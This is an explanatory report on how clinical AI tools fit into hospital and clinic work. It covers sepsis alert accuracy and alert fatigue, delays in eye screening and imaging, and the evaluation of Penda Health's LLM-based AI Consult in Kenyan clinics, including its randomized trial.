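*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports results close to the invented example. At three hospitals near Boston, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, the new model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%.

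| Model and setting | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan (Wong, Otles and colleagues) | 33% | 12% of flagged stays |
| Epic version 2, four health systems (Wong, Currey and colleagues) | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% of flagged stays |
| Epic version 2, three Boston-area hospitals (Tuttle and colleagues) | 62% | 14.5% of flagged stays |
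| TREWS, five hospitals (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*) | 82% | 38% of evaluated alerts |

These figures for Epic's model count each hospital stay once, which makes the alerts look more accurate than they seem to the staff who receive them. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, about 4% of the positive predictions were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that hospitals would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours. Both calculations count a persistently high score repeatedly, but hospitals can mute repeat alerts, so staff may see fewer pop-ups than these ratios suggest.

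In a simulation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that eight hours of muting also made the model worse at telling patients apart. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They suggest that an early false alert can silence a later one that would have mattered. For example, a false alert at 8 a.m. would mute the system until 4 p.m., so a patient who began to deteriorate at 2 p.m. would not trigger an alert.

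Hospitals can also raise the alert threshold, which reduces interruptions but misses more cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The replacement used a stricter threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It beat its target for false positives but caught 76% of cases instead of the intended 80%.

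### Can alerts help patients even when most are false?

Randomized studies suggest that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one such study, which included 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An early-warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time between arrival and antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the improvement, because the message went to someone whose job included getting the drug to the patient.

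In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Staff were already giving antibiotics quickly, so the alert had less delay to remove.

Evidence on survival is weaker. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower in emergency departments with sepsis alerts. Hospitals often train staff and change their sepsis routine when they install an alert, so the software may not account for all of the improvement in before-and-after studies. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured clinical outcomes, while the rest tested how well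 the models predicted sepsis.

A low positive predictive value therefore does not prove that an alert does harm. But these studies mostly measured outcomes in patients with sepsis. The burden of false alerts falls largely on everyone else, including patients without sepsis whom staff examined unnecessarily and patients who had to wait during those examinations.

### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue is when people respond less to alerts after many have been false or unhelpful. It could start quickly, because a new nurse whose first ten alerts are all false learns from experience to see the alert as meaningless. If 14% of alerts are correct, the chance of this happening is about one in five. If only 4% are correct, it is about two in three.

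Researchers disagree about what causes alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes a cognitive overload model, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to process. Another explanation is desensitization, in which people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital might relieve overload by adding staff, but a nurse with plenty of time could still ignore an alert that had been wrong 30 times.

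Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian sites, mostly about alerts on medicines and recommended care. Some doctors no longer noticed alerts. Others recognized a pop-up by its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Doctors who tried to interpret each alert complained of the effort.

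Several said that a mistake or a new job had made them read alerts properly again, but they soon went back to clicking through them. This fits the earlier finding that people check less when errors are rare.

False alerts can therefore make true ones less effective, and the harm may occur long after the false alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how clinicians come to dismiss alerts automatically and overlook the few that could prevent harm. In the invented case of the woman with a cough, a doctor who had closed dozens of irrelevant allergy warnings might also close the one about her penicillin reaction.

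Too many alerts can also lead a hospital to switch a system off. Michigan paused the Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. Staff still have to go and help when an alert correctly identifies a very ill patient.

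### Why override rates don't show error

Clinicians override, or dismiss, between 49% and 96% of medication and other decision-support alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. A high override rate does not necessarily mean that clinicians are ignoring advice, although hospitals often treat it as a sign of that. In the invented sepsis example, 16 of the 114 alerts are true, so a clinician who judged every alert perfectly would override the other 98, or 86%. A colleague who overrode 98 alerts at random would have the same rate but dismiss about 14 of the 16 true ones.

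The override rate mostly reflects how many alerts are false or irrelevant. To learn whether clinicians are making mistakes, a hospital has to review a sample of overridden alerts and count how many patients needed action. It should do the same for accepted alerts, since acting on a false one can lead to unnecessary antibiotics or tests.

Response times are also hard to interpret, because a log could record a quick override for very different reasons. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed found alerts useful even when they dismissed them within moments, because a glance was enough to remind them of something. More senior doctors said they felt less fatigue than they had as juniors, because they were more confident and could respond appropriately with less effort. One doctor recalled choosing "advice ignored" as a junior without really knowing why.

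### When the output comes too late

An alert has to arrive before the decision it is meant to influence. A correct prediction can therefore be useless if latency, the time from the triggering event to the tool's output, is too long.

Part of the first Epic sepsis model's apparent accuracy came from predictions that were too late to help because a clinician had already acted. Its developers had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The University of Michigan reports that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score fell to 0.63 when the researchers used a different definition of sepsis and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

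The newer model gives more warning, with a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patients it correctly flagged met the criteria for sepsis. But it needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour, so the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria in that hour without one. Faster software wouldn't help these patients, because the model would still need the laboratory result.

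Staff take time to respond to alerts, which adds further delay. They evaluated 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. At Emory Healthcare, the health system where the new Epic model gave the least notice, half of the model's correct warnings came less than two hours before sepsis. If staff there responded at the TREWS pace, they would not get to many of those warnings until the patient already had sepsis.

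### When the patient waits for the AI

The best-known field study of waiting is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google AI system to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. Nurses had previously photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. With the AI, a patient could have a result during the same visit.

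The tool had worked well on good photographs, but many clinics couldn't take them. Nurses often worked in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images they submitted in the first six months. When it rejected one, the nurse could retake it or refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease in the photograph. Because of blurred images, some patients faced a trip to the specialist and a day off work.

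Slow internet connections caused the other delay. Uploading an image could take 60 to 90 seconds, and one clinic that usually screened about 200 patients in a session managed only 100 when its connection failed for two hours. Nurses who had looked forward to instant results faced a queue of people who had been waiting since early morning.

A 90-second delay matters only if someone has to stop for it. In a hypothetical clinic, a nurse photographs a patient every three minutes, or 20 an hour. That rate falls to 13 if each patient has to stay in the chair for another 90 seconds until the system accepts the image, but doesn't change if the nurse can photograph the next patient during the upload.

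Beede and colleagues studied how the tool fitted into the clinics but did not compare patients' total waiting time with and without it. A few extra minutes in a queue may be worthwhile if they spare a patient a ten-week wait. The system's strict image standards also protected patients, because a guess based on a poor photograph could have missed disease. But its designers had put the burden of that caution on the nurses and patients.

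### Reading times and queues in imaging

AI can shorten waits when it sends a result directly to the people who have to act. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. Software checked brain scans for a blocked major artery and sent alerts to the stroke team's phones within minutes. The time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. The alert replaced a chain of phone calls and waiting, and the team already knew what to do next.

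AI has also reduced the amount of reading radiologists do. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Lång and colleagues, 2023) reported a 44% drop in the number of readings in the Swedish trial described earlier. Under standard practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk scores. The drop came from removing the second reading of low-risk images, which the trial's cancer detection results suggest had added little.

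Drafting reports with AI gives a smaller gain. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang et al., 2025) found that radiologists took an average of 160 seconds per X-ray report with an AI draft and 189 seconds without one, a reduction of about 15%. The study was observational, and as with AI scribes, the time saved depends on how closely the radiologist compares the draft with the image.

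Reordering a worklist moves some patients forward and others back, so the average wait stays the same unless radiologists also read faster. In the invented example of the woman with a cough, the software moved her X-ray from sixth place to thirty-first. At four minutes per image, that adds 100 minutes to her wait. The delay is reasonable if the 25 patients who overtook her are mostly sicker than her. But a hospital that reports only how much sooner it reads the flagged scans will miss the delay for patients whom the software wrongly scored as low risk.

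### What extra steps cost

Some of the work AI adds is separate from both the alert and the check. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) describes clinicians who have to verify risk scores, acknowledge alerts about things they already know and explain why they departed from a recommendation. When several vendors' tools run in the same record, they can issue overlapping alerts and ask for the same information twice. Modi argues that hospitals often add these tasks without removing old ones.

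Record logs show roughly how much time alerts take, though mostly for alerts that don't use AI. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took inpatient staff about 71 hours, or just under five seconds each. The total is a small burden for a whole health system, but five seconds is too short to check most alerts against the patient or the record. At one minute each, the alerts would take 885 hours a month.

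Pop-ups that ask for information take longer. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* timed an alert that prompted staff in cancer clinics to screen patients for smoking. Completing it took an average of 53 seconds per visit and postponing it took 52, so staff who put it off saved almost no time during that visit and left the same task for later. On average, the alert appeared 2.7 times for each completion, and in one clinic it appeared nearly 13 times.

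Asking for an explanation makes overriding slower still. If each of the 98 false alerts in the sepsis example required 50 seconds of typing, staff would spend 82 minutes justifying correct decisions not to act. A written reason can be useful to a later doctor or to someone auditing the tool. But agreeing becomes the easier choice when it takes only a click and disagreeing requires a reason. Modi suggests that clinicians may then follow the AI because it seems safer for them, especially if managers track how often they override it. Modi describes this as a risk but does not measure it.

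When an LLM isn't connected to the patient's record, doctors have the extra step of typing in the details. The doctor of the woman with a cough had to describe her to the LLM, and left out the old letter about penicillin. Connecting the LLM to the record would remove the typing and might also supply the letter, so hospitals can remove this step without losing a check.

Reconciling the AI's output with one's own judgment also takes time, but this is how clinicians check the output. The lung cancer radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study spent a lot of extra effort working out why the AI's results differed from their own judgments, and they were the ones who used those results thoughtfully. A hospital that counted all added minutes as waste would try to eliminate that effort along with the duplicate data entry.

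More accurate alerts don't necessarily make clinicians' workload feel lighter. Modi describes a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. This is a correlation based on self-reports, and the clinicians who received the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients. Still, it suggests that hospitals should track how many alerts each person receives as well as the share that are correct.

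### Attention to the patient

A five-second pop-up can disrupt a visit for longer than five seconds if it makes a doctor lose track of what the patient was saying. It can also weaken the doctor's check on another tool. Suppose the sepsis warning had appeared just as the woman with a cough mentioned the streak of blood. Her doctor might have missed the remark while choosing a reason from the menu, and would then have had no memory of it to compare with the scribe's "no blood in sputum".

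Modi argues that attending to alerts and documentation reduces eye contact and disrupts conversation, and that frequent alarms can make patients and families anxious. Both claims are plausible, but the essay includes no measurements of eye contact or conversation. The sepsis studies above don't either, since they measured predictions, antibiotics and deaths. AI scribes may have the opposite effect by letting doctors look up from the keyboard, but most of the evidence for this comes from doctors' own impressions.

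Research on interruptions in general gives reason for concern about alerts. Westbrook and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, watched 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 doses of medicine. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, and 13% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Busy or difficult shifts could cause both interruptions and errors, so the interruptions may not explain the whole increase. Most of the interruptions also came from people rather than software.

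Studies of wearable monitors, which track patients' vital signs continuously, are more relevant to AI alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Nurses described extra workload and interruptions, and some had deliberately disabled alarms. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and many of these devices use simple thresholds instead of AI.

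During a procedure, the clinician is already searching the screen for disease, so a false prompt competes for their attention. In *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, Hassan and colleagues (2020) counted the false prompts in 40 colonoscopies that used AI. They found about 27 per examination, mostly caused by folds and other features of the bowel wall. Doctors dismissed nearly all of them at once, and the false prompts added only about 1% to the time spent withdrawing the camera and inspecting the bowel. Unlike the sepsis alerts, a false box on the image takes little time to dismiss, because the doctor can already see the evidence needed to reject it and the box disappears without a click.

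Alerts may have drawbacks besides the time they take. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time for polyp detection and eye gaze*, Troya and colleagues (2022) tracked the eye movements of endoscopists watching colonoscopy videos. With AI, the endoscopists moved their eyes less across the image, mistook normal tissue for polyps more often, and spotted polyps no faster. A doctor who waits for the AI to draw a box around a polyp may search the rest of the screen less thoroughly, which would make it harder to notice a growth the AI has missed. But doctors may search differently in real procedures, where they steer the camera themselves.

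Ambulance crews have to attend to the patient, the surroundings and one another at the same time. For *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, who worried that AI would add friction and interfere with the shared awareness their teams depend on. These worries are mostly expectations about future tools. The paper also cites a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still completed well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less about the case. If stress has the same effect in real emergencies, a crew might keep acknowledging an AI's prompts correctly while missing what the patient or a colleague just said.

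Some alerts would free up doctors' attention. One doctor in Newton and colleagues' study wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day remembering to check for results. Such an alert is almost never false, and it saves doctors from interrupting their own work several times to check.

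## What happened when Kenyan clinics built AI review into patient visits?

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, wanted to give its clinicians AI advice without overwhelming them with alerts. After a clinician examines the patient and writes notes, Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an LLM to review the notes for mistakes. The clinician still has to check the LLM's comments because some of them are wrong.

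Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

### A button that confident clinicians didn't press

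The first version, launched in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button in the electronic record and chose a type, such as a short summary or a comprehensive consultation. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found from usage logs that use rose slowly, from 4% to 47% of visits in the first eight months, so Penda presumably reached 60% later.

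Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed clinicians and other staff. Some clinicians used the tool for many tasks, while others saved it for complex cases or for confirming decisions they had already made. They might not ask at all if a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that a tool that clinicians have to ask for help will go unused when they are overconfident. The reasoning is sound, since a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. But the interviews can't show how often overconfident clinicians skipped the tool, because nobody checked whether clinicians were right in the visits where they didn't ask.

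Clinicians also wanted advice they could read quickly, choosing the short summary in 61% of requests and the comprehensive consultation in 15%. Nine of those interviewed thought the tool could lengthen visits, while 13 said it saved them time they would have spent seeking a colleague's opinion. Several complained of slow internet and advice that didn't fit Kenya, such as recommending medicines that weren't available there. The LLM also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

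### Which advice clinicians followed

The first version's advice was mostly good, but clinicians ignored much of it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the comprehensive consultation. The reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' initial notes and judged that 7.8% of the LLM's responses contained potentially harmful advice. In 62% of visits, the clinician changed nothing in response to the LLM.

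More worryingly, clinicians seemed to follow bad advice more readily than good. They fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The 22% figure may be slightly too low, because it appears to include every visit in which a clinician stuck with a risky plan, even the 58 in which the LLM had not given helpful guidance. Without those visits, it would be about 25%, still less than half the figure for harmful advice.

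Part of the gap may exist because some bad advice takes little effort to follow. The researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns. In most of them, the LLM had endorsed or overlooked a mistake already in the clinician's notes, rather than suggesting something harmful itself. Following an endorsement requires no action, while acting on a correction means rewriting the plan and perhaps calling the patient back. This can't explain the whole gap, because only 37 of the 115 cases were major concerns. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

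### A traffic light in the background

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025 that no longer waited for a request. Whenever a clinician finished typing in a key field and moved on, the software sent the notes so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The key fields covered the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The LLM returned one of three colours, with a reason and a suggested action:

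- a green tick, meaning no concerns
- a yellow bell, meaning a moderate concern that the clinician could open or ignore
- a red pop-up, meaning a safety-critical concern that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians could acknowledge a red alert and still leave their decision unchanged.

Njeri describes a case in which the AI review worked well. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur that wasn't in her notes, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says about half of the tool's recommendations help her and the rest are seldom wrong.

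### Getting the timing right

Penda first considered running the review only when a patient left the consulting room for the laboratory or pharmacy. This would have interrupted clinicians less, but testing showed that the advice came too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and it was awkward to change it. Penda instead had the AI review each field as the clinician left it, so that the advice could arrive before that conversation.

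Reviewing too early also caused trouble. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field. If an alert about an earlier step appeared while a clinician was still writing the notes, acknowledging it sent the unfinished notes for review, which could set off another red alert. Engineers changed the trigger to break this cycle.

At first, the screen showed nothing when the LLM found no concerns. Clinicians couldn't tell whether the review had finished, so they waited in case an alert was coming. Penda hadn't expected this problem. The green tick let clinicians move on, although they might also take it as proof that nothing was wrong.

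Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do better on difficult health questions. But they found that fast responses mattered more for getting clinicians to use the tool.

Even with a fast model, the advice came late. Penda staff who shadowed clinicians in the first month found that responses had slowed sharply as more people used the tool at once. Engineers rewrote the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

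Penda also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. In early tests, the LLM raised one whenever details were missing from the patient's history. Asking for these details was reasonable, but recording them all would have required far more documentation than Penda's clinicians normally did. Penda loosened that threshold to prevent alert fatigue, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool initially raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

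### Why red alerts made little difference at first

Penda tracked clinicians' responses with its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the LLM's last response was still red for at least one part of the visit, such as the diagnosis or treatment. If a clinician changed a decision after a red alert, the LLM reviewed it again, and the colour would probably change to yellow or green.

Half of the clinicians at each clinic had access to the tool. The LLM reviewed the other half's notes in the same way but did not show them the results, so Penda could measure how often visits would have ended in red without alerts. At the start of the first month, 35–40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the alerts were having almost no effect.

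There were several possible reasons. Some alerts came too late because responses were slow, and at first red alerts did not appear reliably. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. According to OpenAI, clinicians also ignored red alerts because they didn't know how important the alerts were.

One infant died after coming to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because it was not yet recording acknowledgements.

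From March 2025, Penda coached its clinicians. Colleagues who used the tool well explained its strengths and limits, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, which was a big change for some. It also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers, and many were surprised by where they ranked.

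The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda had made the software faster and more reliable at around the same time, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from coaching. The clinicians with the lowest rates went from leaving about 20% of visits in red to leaving almost none. Those with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, possibly because they had disengaged, according to Korom and colleagues.

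### Does the target reward judgment or compliance?

A clinician can clear a red alert by correcting a mistake, by adding a sentence that changes the LLM's rating, or by abandoning a sound decision. All three lower the left-in-red rate. A clinician with perfect judgment would leave a visit in red whenever the alert was wrong, and could rank below a colleague who accepted every alert on this measure.

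Penda's clinicians reported wrong alerts. One received red alerts for prescribing injections, despite having recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Another said giving a single immediate dose could trigger a red alert for incomplete treatment.

The target is useful only if the colours match the quality of care closely enough. Korom and colleagues had doctors look for errors in a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had seen the tool's advice. The table shows how often the doctors found an error, grouped by the last colour the LLM gave.

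| Part of the visit | Errors when left in red | Errors when left in yellow | Errors when left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment were much more common in visits with red alerts, so clearing those alerts probably improved care somewhat. The alert colour wasn't useful to clinicians for investigations, and a target for investigations would reward only compliance.

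Even for diagnosis, the doctors found no error in more than half of the visits left in red. A clinician trying to leave no visits in red would therefore feel pressure to change many acceptable diagnoses. Relying on a green tick is also risky, because one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error.

The share of visits with a red alert on the LLM's first review also fell among clinicians who saw the alerts, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. They could also have learned what to write to avoid triggering alerts. The clinics could test this by switching the tool off for a few months and having someone independently examine a sample of the patients.

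### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. (Their two groups add up to 39,579, so the total is probably a typo.) Doctors reviewed 5,666 of them. After coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance.

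These percentages are relative reductions, and errors remained common. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the doctors judged care only from written notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. A doctor may rate a decision more highly when the notes explain it better, even if the patient received the same care. When other LLMs graded the same kind of notes, their ratings generally showed larger improvements than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because the clinicians were writing for an LLM.

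OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and co-wrote the paper with Penda. The doctors didn't know which visits involved the tool, which leaves less room for bias, but a company with a commercial interest in the result helped design how it was measured.

Penda also phoned patients after eight days, but only about four in ten responded. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

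The improvement came with longer visits. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. If they saw patients continuously, they would see about one fewer an hour with the tool. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the LLM reviewed the notes many times. Visits with few reviews took about the same time in both groups.

### No clear benefit to patients in the 2026 trial

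A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports on 9,691 patients who visited Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

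Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the tool may have made no difference.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and some clinicians worked at busier sites than others. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 8.6% of the comparison group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

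An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen. Patients at clinic A are sicker, and the AI group includes more of them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 21 of 700 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |
| Failures overall | 23 of 1,000 (2.3%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

Failures are less common with AI at each clinic but more common overall. The trial's adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for where each patient was treated and by whom. But a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves some caution, especially when it rests on fewer than 200 failures. The AI group had slightly more treatment failures before adjustment. The 23% decrease that Michigan Public describes, which was not statistically significant, is the adjusted reduction in the odds of failure.

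The researchers designed the trial to detect a very large effect, a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and it could not reliably detect much smaller ones. The adjusted results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

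The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the 2025 study ended. Unless Penda kept the same groups, some clinicians working without the tool had recently used it and may have kept habits they learned from it. Agweyu and colleagues note that clinicians at the same clinic could also have shared what they learned.

Doctors were again more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasizes this result in its title. But the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, used malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure, though the numbers for some of these outcomes were small.

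The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the three extra minutes from the 2025 study had nearly disappeared. The two studies may have measured visits differently. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians may have spent less time responding to alerts than they had under Penda's coaching.

### Were clinicians wrong to resist red alerts?

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases (definitely in 49.4% and mostly in 42.4%), at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

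The panel judged whether each clinician's choice to follow or not follow the advice was clinically justified, and concluded that 71.6% of these choices were not. This percentage is not the share of patients who were mistreated. Matching the counts in the trial's flow diagram to its totals gives the following breakdown.

| How far the clinician followed the advice | Decisions | Justified, according to the panel |
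|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not at all | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

In about two-thirds of the decisions the panel judged unjustified, the clinician had followed part of the advice. The panel seems to have treated full agreement as right and anything less as wrong, with few exceptions. But following part of a recommendation can be the best response, for example when one of the suggested tests isn't available or the patient can't afford it. If the clinician didn't write down the reason, the panel could have mistaken a sensible decision for a careless one.

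Red alerts were supposed to mark safety-critical problems, and the panel thought clinicians handled most of them badly, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many patients had infections that would probably have cleared up anyway, and 14 days is too short to see the effects of, say, untreated high blood pressure. Some red alerts may also have concerned gaps in the notes that made no difference to treatment.

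Clinicians probably ignored some good advice, since nearly all of it was safe and they fully followed only a fifth of it. To find out how much this mattered, the panel would have to judge each part of the advice separately, with access to the clinician's reasons, and record the likely harm of leaving it out.

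## Which designs direct checking to the outputs that need it?

Penda's traffic light was meant to draw clinicians' attention to the decisions most likely to need a second look. Other designs try to do this by explaining the output, asking for the clinician's own answer first, linking statements to their evidence or giving risky cases more reviewers. The evidence is strongest for giving risky cases more reviewers, because a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women counted the cancers that screening missed. Researchers have tested most of the other designs only on written cases, and some of these designs can make wrong advice more convincing.

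| Design | Intended effect | Extra time for the clinician | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-specific warning | Marks doubtful outputs | A glance, plus a check of each marked output | A wrong output looks safe |
| Explanation | Gives reasons the clinician can test | Time to read it | A wrong output becomes more persuasive |
| Own judgment first | Gives the clinician a view to compare with the AI's | The time the task takes without AI | The clinician abandons a correct view |
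| Source link | Makes the evidence quick to find | Time to open and read the source | The source looks relevant but doesn't support the claim |
| Allocation by risk | Gives risky cases more review | Often less in total | Errors get through among "low-risk" cases |
| Audits and planted errors | Measure whether review works | Extra review, often by someone else | Too few cases to reveal rare errors |

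### Warnings about particular outputs

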